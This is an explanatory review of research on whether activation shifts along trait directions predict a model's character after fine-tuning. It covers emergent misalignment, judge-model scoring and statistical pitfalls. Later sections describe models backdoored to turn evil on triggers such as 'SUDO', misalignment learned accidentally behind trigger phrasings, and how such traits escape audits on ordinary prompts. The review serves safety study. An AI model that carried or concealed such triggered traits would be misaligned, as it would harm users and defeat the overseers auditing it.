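# Activation shifts along trait directions as predictors of a model's character after fine-tuning

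## What is measured: trait directions, activation shifts and trait scores

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill or a tone. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own patient leaflets. Fine-tuning can also have unwanted effects, such as making the model more sycophantic (readier to flatter users and agree with them), more malicious, or more prone to invent facts. Researchers call lasting tendencies like these "traits", and in this literature a model's "character" is the set of traits it shows across many different questions.

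Chen and colleagues (2025), in a paper on what they call persona vectors, reported that the further fine-tuning moved a model's average internal state along a direction for a trait, the more strongly the model tended to show that trait afterwards. The shift is measured inside the fine-tuned model, while a second model scores the trait by grading the fine-tuned model's answers. Both measurements depend on choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently.

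### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. The list after a given layer is the activation at that layer and token. Papers also call this running total the residual stream. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B for its experiments on traits, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for every measurement, an Alibaba model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

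A list of 5,120 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on graph paper. A model has "directions" inside it only in the sense that this space has directions. Distances in one model's space can't be compared with distances in another's. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) uses Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and warns against comparing magnitudes between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, whose activations hold 3,584 and 5,120 numbers respectively.

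Activations exist only while the model is computing. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the billions of stored numbers that the layers use to compute those activations. In supervised fine-tuning, a training program gives the model a prompt and a desired answer, calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After hundreds or thousands of these adjustments, the same prompt produces different activations and therefore different answers.

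Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices (rectangular tables of weights). For one such matrix W, the model then computes with

W + s · B · A

where s is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices that the training adjusts. Say W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, about 26.2 million weights. B then has 5,120 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,120 columns, where r is the rank. At rank 32 the pair holds 327,680 numbers, or 1.25% of the original matrix. At rank 1 it holds 10,240, and the restriction is severe: whatever the input, a rank-1 addition can only push that matrix's output back and forth along one fixed line. Researchers use both ends of this range. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) include a single rank-1 adapter (the usual name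 for the trained addition) as well as rank-32 adapters spread through the same Qwen model.

LoRA is popular largely because it is cheaper than full fine-tuning. For their 32-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt needed eight H100 data-centre processors for full fine-tuning but only one GB10, a chip for desktop machines, for LoRA. If the adapter is kept separate from the frozen weights, as in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers can also switch it off to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

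### Making a trait direction

A trait direction is the model's mean activation when it shows a trait minus its mean activation when it does not. Bhalla and colleagues describe in full how to compute one. They used the procedure from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which had applied Chen and colleagues' method to 240 traits, and changed only the judge.

For a trait such as playfulness, Bhalla and colleagues have the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write a grading rubric and five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be playful, and the other tells it to be the opposite. The model under study then answers 240 questions under each of the ten prompts, which makes 2,400 answers. The questions cover varied subjects, such as ethics, technical explanation and everyday advice, so that the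 result doesn't depend on any single topic. A judge model grades every answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. The researchers discard refusals, then keep answers to the playful prompts that score at least 50 and answers to the opposite prompts that score at most 50.

Next they run each surviving answer back through the model and record the activations. At each layer they average over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the system prompt and the question, so that one answer yields one point per layer. Then they average the points on each side and subtract:

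v = (mean activation over answers that show the trait) − (mean activation over answers that do not)

The subtraction should cancel what the two sides share, such as the language, the chat format and the topics of the questions. It gives one vector per layer. Bhalla and colleagues used only the vector at layer 24 for their training experiments and scaled it to length 1.

Other groups use the same method with different sample sizes. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and requires a score of at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Neural Transparency* (2025) builds its vectors from 400 answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also defines the vector as the mean over trait-expressing answers minus the mean over the rest. The term therefore has a fairly settled meaning, though sample sizes vary a lot.

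It is less clear how cleanly the subtraction isolates a trait. Bhalla and colleagues record the activations with the system prompt still in front of the answer, so the difference may contain some trace of the instruction to be playful as well as the playfulness itself. The filtering can also fail. If fewer than five answers pass the filter on either side, the procedure uses the unfiltered set instead. This happened only for "evil", the trait that safety researchers most want to track.

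Nadaf controls for wording differently. The model writes an answer once, under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then feeds that answer back to it twice, first behind a system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and then behind one that presents the same speaker as cautious. Every token of the answer is identical in the two passes, so the difference in activations can't come from word choice. It can only reflect how the model represents the speaker, and it still includes the full effect of the instruction. Nadaf keeps four directions per subject area from these differences instead of one.

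Trait directions can also be computed without instructed personas. Drake and Eberstadt sort answers into harmful and harmless ones and take the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and *Actionable Activation Directions* uses the same formula. Drake and Eberstadt's approach is somewhat circular, because they took their direction from models that had already gone wrong under LoRA training. They acknowledge that this direction and their measurements of LoRA models share a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and they use held-out data to limit the problem. A direction taken from the original model and fixed before any fine-tuning is a safer basis for a claim about prediction.

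### Drift, shift and cosine

With a direction in hand, the next step is to measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model. Run the same set of prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and average the activations at one layer. The activation drift, written Δ, is the difference:

Δ = (mean activation of the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation of the original model)

The drift is a vector with thousands of entries, and most of it may have nothing to do with the trait. The trait shift is the part that lies along the trait direction v:

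trait shift = (Δ · v) / |v|

The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The bars mean the length of the vector. Dividing the shift by the length of the whole drift gives the drift cosine, which always lies between −1 and +1:

drift cosine = trait shift / |Δ|

Suppose a model has only two numbers in each activation, its drift is (3, 4) and the trait direction is (1, 0). The trait shift is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The drift has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A second model with drift (6, 8) has moved twice as far in the same direction, so its shift is 6 and its cosine is still 0.6. A third with drift (3, 0) has the same shift as the first but a cosine of 1, because it has moved only along the trait direction. A negative shift or cosine means the model has moved away from the trait.

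The shift and the cosine can rank the same models differently. If behaviour depends on how far a model has moved toward the trait, the shift is the natural predictor. But Drake and Eberstadt prefer the cosine, because a large shift can be a by-product of a large overall change. In their experiments, the total drift under full fine-tuning was about 1.75 times as long as under rank-1 LoRA on the same data, so the same shift would have been a smaller share of the total under full fine-tuning.

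Cosines in real models are much smaller than 0.6. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.014 in absolute value, so a drift cosine of 0.1 is much larger than chance would typically produce. Even so, only 1% of the drift's squared length lies along the trait direction in that case, because this share is the square of the cosine.

Random directions may be too easy a comparison, though, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Two vectors can have a high cosine similarity merely because both have large components along those high-variance directions. Drake and Eberstadt compared a persona direction from the base version of their model (before its training as an assistant) with one from the chat version. The cosine similarity was about 0.80, but it fell to about 0.31 after they rescaled the space to even out the variation.

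### Where to read the activations

The formula for the drift does not specify which tokens to average over. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines and uses the two usual choices. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the question but not yet written anything. The second is the average over all the tokens of the answer. *Persona Matters* adds a third option, the average over the prompt, but its reported experiments use the answer average.

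At the last prompt token, the original and fine-tuned models have received the same text, so any difference between their activations must come from the changed weights. This measurement is also available before the model answers, so it can serve as a forecast. However, it relies on a single token, often part of the chat formatting, and a trait may only appear as the model generates its answer. It also assumes that the trait direction, which researchers usually build from tokens inside answers, has the same meaning at the end of a prompt, which may not be true.

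The average over the answer covers the model while it is showing the trait or failing to, but the original and fine-tuned models write different answers. Suppose the fine-tuned model has learned to open every reply with praise for the user. If the original model were given those replies, its activations would probably also lie further along the sycophancy direction, since that direction came from activations on sycophantic text. The measured shift then mixes a change in how the model processes text with a change in the text. The same praise will also lead a judge to give a higher sycophancy score. A correlation between shift and score could therefore arise partly because both reflect the same text, which would make it much less interesting than it sounds.

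Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, take the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations on responses and project it onto a direction for malice. If each model responded in its own words, the difference also reflects the wording of the responses. Giving both models the same text avoids this. Drake and Eberstadt measure drift on a fixed set of probes and describe the sign of the result as independent of what the models generate.

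### Trait scores and judge models

The second number, the trait score, is a grade for the model's behaviour. Tens of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so researchers give a judge model each question and answer, along with a written description of the trait, and it scores the answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present). Su and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Under their rubrics, an answer scores high for malice if the model actively tries to harm or manipulate people, for sycophancy if it agrees or praises excessively, and for hallucination if it makes up facts to appear knowledgeable.

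They do not simply take the number that the judge writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Su and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, use the probabilities on all the whole numbers from 0 to 100. With p(s) for the probability of score s, the trait score is

trait score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

where both sums run from s = 0 to s = 100. Suppose the judge gives probability 0.5 to "80", 0.3 to "90" and 0.2 to the word "REFUSAL", which the rubric tells it to write when the model has declined to answer. The top sum is 40 + 27 = 67, the bottom sum is 0.8, and the score is 83.75. The averaging yields a finer scale than a single written number would. If the bottom sum comes out below 0.25, Su and colleagues leave the answer out, because the judge has put most of its probability on something other than a score.

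Because the average excludes answers that the judge confidently labels as refusals, a model that refused nine malicious requests and answered the tenth maliciously could get a high malice score from that one answer. A trait score is therefore easier to interpret alongside a refusal rate.

Judges also make mistakes. The hallucination rubric gives the judge the question and the answer but no reference text, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. It can miss fabrications and mark true but obscure statements as invented. Bhalla and colleagues found that their judge's ratings of trait strength followed the density of surface markers, so a model pushed too hard toward playfulness could still rate highly after its text became incoherent. Nadaf reports that a judge's alignment scores clustered on about ten values, so a count based on a cut-off of 30 mostly reflects how often the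 judge gave one particular score.

Checks against other graders give some support to the judge's scores. Drake and Eberstadt compared their judge, a Qwen3 model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 678 answers and found 97.8% agreement on which ones were misaligned and a correlation of 0.976 between the scores. They also checked 100 of the judgements themselves and agreed with all of them. But when misaligned answers are rare, a judge that never flagged any would still agree with GPT-4o most of the time, so the correlation is more informative than the agreement rate. Two language models can also agree because they make the same errors. In addition, a judge has usually filtered the answers used to compute the trait direction. If the same rubric is later used to grade the fine-tuned models, its quirks affect both the activation shift along that direction and the trait score.

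### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. As Nadaf recounts, the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code was framed as material for a security course. Turner and colleagues later produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and even with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). In the usual test, a judge rates each answer for alignment and for coherence, both from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned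 if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50, so that gibberish is excluded. The rates depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a preregistered set of 48. The rates also depend on the denominator. In one replication by Drake and Eberstadt, the misaligned answers from a single run made up 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers.

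## The correlation across fine-tuned models

Chen and colleagues used two fairly small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed directions for seven traits, according to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which entities in a language model could count as minds. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and supplementary ones covered optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reused both models, the 0-to-100 judge and four of the training sets: abnormal opinions, code with security holes, bad medical advice, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

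*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes the correlation between trait shift and trait score across fine-tuned models as strong but gives no coefficient. Each model provides one data point. The paper also mentions that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more evil. This example is useful because the invalid solutions contain no malice for the model to copy.

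### Replications

As of October 2026, no independent replication appears to report a coefficient for the correlation between trait shift and trait score across several fine-tuned models, so the estimate of its strength rests on one group's measurements. Some later experiments suggest a similar relationship, and the closest to a replication is by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues themselves.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, on wrong answers in four domains: arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, then rewrote them three times under instructions to make them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five training sets per domain, from slightly wrong to absurd. A set of correct answers served as a control. After training, each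 model answered 50 neutral questions without a system prompt, and the researchers projected its activations onto eight trait directions.

In all four domains, the models drifted further along these directions as the training answers became more wrong. The largest shifts were toward dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Behaviour also got worse. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. So shift and misbehaviour increased together in a model that Chen and colleagues had not used. The shift and misalignment measurements also used different questions, which makes it less likely that both numbers just reflect the same text.

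This is still weaker evidence than a replication. The behavioural measure was a general rate of misaligned answers, whereas a direct test would compare the shift toward dishonesty with a score for dishonesty. Wrongness in the training data also increases both the shift and the rate of misaligned answers, and any two quantities that increase with wrongness will correlate across the five training sets, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A more informative comparison would hold wrongness fixed and check whether the domain with the larger shift also has the more misaligned model.

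Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report correlation coefficients only for a different predictor, the model's belief in what it learned. They trained models to assert false versions of 12 recent news facts, then used a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) to measure how far each finished model still represented the true version as true. The more this belief had survived, the more misaligned the model was. With one outlying fact left out, the correlation was 0.96 for models that had only received an instruction to assert the falsehood, and 0.80 for models whose training data described a world in which it was true. Measurements inside a finished model other than those along trait directions can therefore also correlate strongly with misalignment.

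For coefficients over a series of fine-tuned models, the nearest work concerns social bias. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, tested whether a change in a model's internal associations goes with a change in its biased behaviour. They don't use a trait direction. They take the average final-layer activation for a sentence about a social group and describe it by its cosine similarity to each of 1,000 neutral "anchor" sentences. The resulting list of 1,000 similarities can be compared between the original and the fine-tuned model, even if training has rearranged the activation space. For each group they then calculate

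B = (mean distance to negative sentences) − (mean distance to positive sentences)

where a positive sentence might be "This person is trustworthy" and a negative one "This person is unreliable". The shift, ΔB, is the fine-tuned model's B minus the original's. A negative ΔB means that the model now places the group closer to the negative sentences.

The study measured biased behaviour on three benchmarks for three model families, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, for 18 settings in total. ΔB correlated with the change in biased behaviour in 15 of them. On a benchmark of agreement with stereotypes, the correlation under full fine-tuning was −0.84 for Llama and −0.82 for Mistral. A negative correlation is expected because a lower ΔB means more bias. The correlation was weaker under LoRA, and for Gemma it was near zero on one benchmark (r = −0.04).

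These results make it more plausible that an internal shift can track behaviour across fine-tuned models, but they also show that the relation can fail when the model family or training method changes. In earlier research on bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared internal and behavioural measures over many trained models in 2021 and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, as Jeliński and colleagues recount. The strongest negative results of that kind concerned static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, so they may not carry over to activations in a modern chat model.

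### What "predict" means here

Developers can measure the shift in the 2025 finding only after fine-tuning, because the formula uses the fine-tuned model's mean activation. They therefore can't use it to predict the result of a training run beforehand, only to help estimate how the finished model will behave in tests that nobody has run yet.

Say a developer has fine-tuned the same original model 20 times and has both a trait shift and a trait score for each result. They could fit a straight line,

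expected trait score = a + b · (trait shift)

and use it to estimate the score of a twenty-first model from its shift alone. A correlation over the first 20 models suggests that this might work. It isn't a test of it, because the same models supplied the line and the coefficient. A proper test would fix a and b, train models on new kinds of data, and measure the errors.

A prediction made after fine-tuning can still save work. Jeliński and colleagues report that their method audits a model in about three minutes and uses between 3 and 50 times less computation than the benchmarks it would replace. They also tested it as an alarm for when ΔB falls below a threshold. Such alarms are often judged by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with increased bias gets a more alarming reading than a randomly chosen model without increased bias, so 0.5 is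 guessing and 1 is perfect. Their values ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the model and benchmark, and at the lower end a developer would still need to run the benchmark.

Forecasting the outcome of training requires a quantity that can be measured before training ends. Chen and colleagues also proposed one candidate, the projection of the training data onto a trait direction. Nadaf tested another, a reading taken at the first training step.

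### How to read the coefficient

The usual measure is Pearson's r. With x for the shift of each model, y for its score and bars for the averages over all the models,

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

The correlation r runs from −1 to +1. A model increases the numerator if its shift and score are both above average or both below, and decreases it if one is above and the other below. Dividing by the square root removes the units, so r doesn't depend on how large a particular model's activations are.

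At r = 0.9, a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in scores (the square of r). If the scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the errors around the line have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Errors of that size are small enough to separate a model that scores 10 from one that scores 90, but the line is not much help in deciding whether a customer-service model has gone from 10 to 15.

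For fine-tunes of a single original model, r is the same whether y is the final trait score or the change in score, because subtracting the same starting score from every model shifts all the points by the same amount. The choice can affect r when results from different original models are pooled, because their starting scores differ. The scales of their activations also differ, so a separate coefficient for each original model and each trait is easier to interpret.

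The number of models also matters. Drake and Eberstadt report that a different internal measure, based on how much the persona direction matters to the training loss, correctly ranked four harmful datasets by how much broad misalignment they caused. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to misalignment would rank them correctly about 4% of the time. The result is encouraging, but adding one more dataset could make the ranking imperfect.

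But more data points help only if they are independent. In an invented example, three models are fine-tuned on versions of a harmless dataset and three on versions of a harmful one.

| Model (invented) | Trait shift | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, version 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless data, version 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless data, version 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmful data, version 1 | 11 | 85 |
| Harmful data, version 2 | 12 | 90 |
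| Harmful data, version 3 | 13 | 85 |

The average shift is 7 and the average score is about 46.7. The numerator of the formula is 1,200 and the denominator is about 1,218, so r = 0.985. Within each group, however, r is exactly 0. In the harmless group, the shift rises steadily from 1 to 3 while the score rises by 5 and then falls back to where it started. The harmful group follows the same pattern.

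The line through all six points has a slope of about 7.8, which implies that a model with a shift of 3 should score almost 16 points higher than a model with a shift of 1, but the two scores are equal. We can only learn from the shift which dataset a model was fine-tuned on, and the developer already knew that. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.87 to nearly 1, but it assumes six independent models. These six form two clusters, which act much like two points, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

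The same problem could affect the 2025 correlation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they extended a set-up from Chen and colleagues' paper that used two levels of mistakes, so at least some of the original training sets were variants of one another. Two models trained on the same questions, with milder errors in one set of answers and worse errors in the other, have a lot in common. The correlation may still hold, but the number of models on a graph overstates the evidence for it, and coefficients within each family of datasets would be more informative than a single overall figure.

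Jeliński and colleagues provide a real case. For each model family and training method they fine-tuned only two models, one on harmful examples and one on harmless examples. They produced five more by averaging the weights of these two in different proportions:

blended weights = (1 − λ) · (harmless model) + λ · (harmful model)

with λ between 0 and 1. This gives a graded series at little cost. However, the five blends lie on a straight line between the two trained models, so if the two ends differ in both bias and ΔB, the models in between will often fall into line as well. The researchers then treated every pairing of a model with a social group as one observation. On a benchmark with nine groups, seven models yield 63 points, all from two training runs. The differences between groups do carry some extra information, because a good measure should show which groups a model has become more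 biased against. Still, a p-value below 0.001 for pooled points of this kind exaggerates how surely the relation would hold for a third training run on different data.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public repository where developers share models. Many different people had trained these models, often for purposes unrelated to safety. The researchers tested them on 1,523 safety-related prompts in 13 categories, had a judge model grade each response from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests, and subtracted the original model's average score. They wanted to train models to describe such changes in words, but the collection could also be used to test the 2025 finding if each model's trait shift were measured. This would be a much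 harder and more realistic test than one using models that researchers had deliberately corrupted, because most of the behavioural changes would probably be small and the training data would not divide neatly into good and bad.

### Is it this trait's direction?

Even a high coefficient for sycophancy from a sound sample would leave it unclear whether the sycophancy direction itself matters. If almost any measure of change predicted sycophancy equally well, the result would be that models which change more behave worse, and simpler measures than trait directions could show this. The sycophancy direction would need to outperform some simpler or less relevant predictors to support a claim of specificity.

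An obvious rival is the direction for another trait. Beckmann and Butlin note that Chen and colleagues found trait vectors shifting together during fine-tuning. If a model moves toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination all at once, its shift toward evil may predict its sycophancy score quite well. The fair comparison correlates every shift with every score and checks whether each score goes best with its own direction. Researchers can also calculate a partial correlation, which measures how much one shift adds once the other is known. With x for the sycophancy shift, z for the evil shift and y for the sycophancy score, it is

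(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

If all three ordinary correlations were 0.9 (again invented), the partial correlation would be (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.47. Controlling for a related trait can therefore cut a correlation of 0.9 nearly in half, even if the 0.9 was calculated correctly.

The total length of the drift is another rival, and here correlations behave in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose fine-tuning pushes every model along the same line d, and the models differ only in how far they go. Model i then has the drift cᵢ · d, and its shift along any direction v is

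cᵢ · (d · v) / |v|

Everything after cᵢ is the same for all the models, and a common factor can change only the sign of a correlation, not its strength. Every direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to d, even a random one, therefore gives an equally strong correlation. For example, the drift (6, 8) is twice as large as the drift (3, 4) along both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real models partly resemble this case, since *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that 24 fine-tunes of one model share a component roughly half as long as each drift.

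Random directions are a standard control. A trait shift much larger than the shift along a random direction is little evidence of a strong correlation across models, because a small shift can correlate just as strongly. It is better to draw many random directions, calculate r for each, and see where the trait direction's r falls among them. The comparison should also include r for the length of the drift.

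*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) measures how often models choose a misaligned option in 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning. Some models change their answers after any fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to alignment. The study therefore first measures how much each model drifts under harmless fine-tuning, and counts a later change only if it is statistically significant and larger than this drift. The same method would work for activations. One could fine-tune the original model on several harmless datasets and measure how far its activations shift along the trait direction.

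The last alternative predictor is a grade on a small sample of the model's answers. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' procedure, each fine-tuned model must answer 50 questions before anyone can measure its shift. A judge model could grade 50 answers to questions about the trait for little extra money. If those grades predicted the score on a large test as well as the shift did, there would be no practical reason to measure activations. The activation measure is most likely to do better when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of a model's answers are misaligned, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 contains no misaligned answers, and an internal measure might still detect the change. A study would have to test this directly by comparing the two methods at equal cost.

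### A forecast that works for harmless training too

Nadaf reports a strong prediction that turned out to be mostly unspecific. To test whether the first step of fine-tuning already indicates what the model will become, Nadaf compares training on insecure code with training on the educational version, which presents the same code as course material.

Because the Qwen model rarely gives misaligned answers, Nadaf measures a preference between answers instead. For each test prompt there is one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin is

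margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. A rising margin means that the model is moving toward the misaligned answer, even if it would not yet write it.

Before training, Nadaf computes two gradients, each a list of slopes with one entry per trainable weight. The first is the gradient of the training loss, which shows which way the first step will push each weight. The second is the gradient of a particular prompt's margin. Multiplying the first step's direction by the margin gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the rate at which the first step should move that prompt's margin. Nadaf then runs the training and measures how far each margin has moved at six points, up to step 375.

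Across prompts, the reading at the first step correlates with later movement at r = 0.77 to 0.80. The slope is nearly the same at step 20 and step 375, so whatever determines which prompts move most is in place almost immediately. Unlike a trait shift, this reading is taken before the training whose effects it predicts.

But each point here is a prompt within one model, so the coefficient compares prompts with each other. Nadaf finds that it mostly reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves under any training. Both the insecure-code dataset and its educational version raised the margin on average. Their first-step readings correlate at 0.99 across prompts, so a prompt that responds strongly to one dataset responds strongly to the other. If the insecure-code reading correlates at 0.80 with the later movement, the educational reading must correlate with it at 0.7 or higher, so a researcher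 could have forecast the movement fairly well from the wrong dataset.

A small part of the signal is specific to the insecure data. The first step on insecure code raises the margin more than the first step on educational code for 69% of prompts, and the average difference is about 7% of the effect they share. Nadaf could detect this difference because the two datasets differ only in framing. But the educational-code models gave more misaligned written answers, the reverse of what one would expect. Across 400 answers per training run, their rate was 4.5 to 8.0%, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the insecure-code models.

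The experiment also shows how badly a random control can mislead. Nadaf uses a cosine to measure how well different training steps line up with the margin. Insecure code reaches 0.0192, thousands of times the 0.0000029 of a random direction, which on its own would suggest an overwhelming link between insecure code and misalignment. But ordinary harmless chat scores higher, at 0.0233, and insecure code with its prompts and answers mismatched scores higher still, at 0.0316.

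*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a similar effect of the questions themselves. It used activations on the test prompts, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores on held-out data. The activations contain no information about the fine-tuning dataset, so this part of the variation must come from the original model and the questions. The training data may explain some of the rest, since different narrow datasets produced different patterns of scores on the same questions.

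## Tests inside single models: triggered traits and reinforcement learning

Models fine-tuned on different data differ in many ways, so a correlation across them can't show which difference is associated with the behaviour. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by studying a single model. They can change its behaviour with a word in the prompt while its weights stay fixed, or train it toward less of a trait and check whether its activations move the same way. An experiment with prompts supports the link between trait shift and trait score. In a small reinforcement learning experiment, the two moved in opposite directions, although only slightly.

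### A trait behind a trigger

Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to show a bad trait when the user's message starts with a trigger, a short string such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO". The three traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, the training set had 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without it, built on the same user questions. The answer displayed the trait when the trigger was present and was otherwise ordinary and helpful. In one example, a user asks whether an ankle that hurts after cold showers is a sign of poor circulation, and the evil answer takes pleasure in the idea of the pain getting worse and recommends ignoring it. The answers never mention the trigger, and the users never ask for anything harmful.

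A thousand examples were enough to teach the models a triggered trait. Without the trigger, scores for all three traits stayed near their original levels in both models. With the trigger, the score for the trained trait rose sharply while the other two stayed low, so the models had learned a particular trait rather than general bad behaviour.

Su and colleagues report projections for only one of these cases, the evil version of Qwen trained on health questions. The projection onto the evil direction and the trait score both stayed near baseline without the trigger and rose when it was present.

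The same weights produced both kinds of answer, so the difference in projection can't come from a different dataset, a higher learning rate or a larger overall change to the weights. However, switching a trigger on and off mostly produces two clusters of points, so it would be more informative to check whether, among the triggered answers alone, the more malicious ones have larger projections.

The rise may also partly reflect the malicious wording of the answers. The trigger "persona: evil" names the trait, so it might shift activations even in the original model, before fine-tuning. Researchers could test for this by giving that model the trigger, or by using only triggers with no related meaning. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from projections as correlational.

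The evil direction may also represent something different when the trigger changes the model's persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputes trait vectors while prompting the model to adopt different personas. It finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona, and that these differences are associated with how well the vectors work as probes. The evil direction still clearly detected a change in the triggered Qwen model, but a shift of a given size may mean something different in a model that has switched to a malicious persona than in one acting as an ordinary assistant.

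### What an average over ordinary prompts can miss

Suppose an auditor who doesn't know about the trigger asks the evil Qwen model a few hundred ordinary questions. The auditor would find almost no trait shift and a trait score near zero. The two measurements agree, so the model would fit well on a graph of shift against score, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning hadn't changed the model's character.

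If a fraction q of the test prompts contain the trigger, the average is

average shift = q · (shift with trigger) + (1 − q) · (shift without trigger)

If a model's activations shifted by 10 along a trait direction on prompts with the trigger and by 0 on all others, a test set with one triggered prompt in a hundred would show an average shift of 0.1, which is easy to mistake for noise. A test set with no triggered prompts would show no shift.

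*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn a trigger by accident when harmful training data is mixed with harmless data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions for emergent misalignment. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Mentioning the maritime industry in a question about making a quick buck raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 4.3%.

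The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to fill in a template and format their answers as Python strings, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code. With this prompt, the models showed the same broad misbehaviour as other emergently misaligned models, rather than writing bad code.

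Further training on harmless data helped more. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a GPT-4o model that had first been trained on insecure code looked aligned on the standard questions. Its rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher with the coding prompt, but still only 0.41%.

Dubiński and colleagues also confirm that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code shows almost no misalignment under ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like a request for teaching materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

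These experiments measured only text, so they don't show how the models' activations shifted on ordinary questions. If the models were like the evil Qwen model, the trait shift on those questions would have been close to zero. Studies that measure shift on neutral prompts, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did, could then miss the trait. The misalignment in their models was broad enough for standard tests to find, and they note that conditional misalignment would be much harder to catch.

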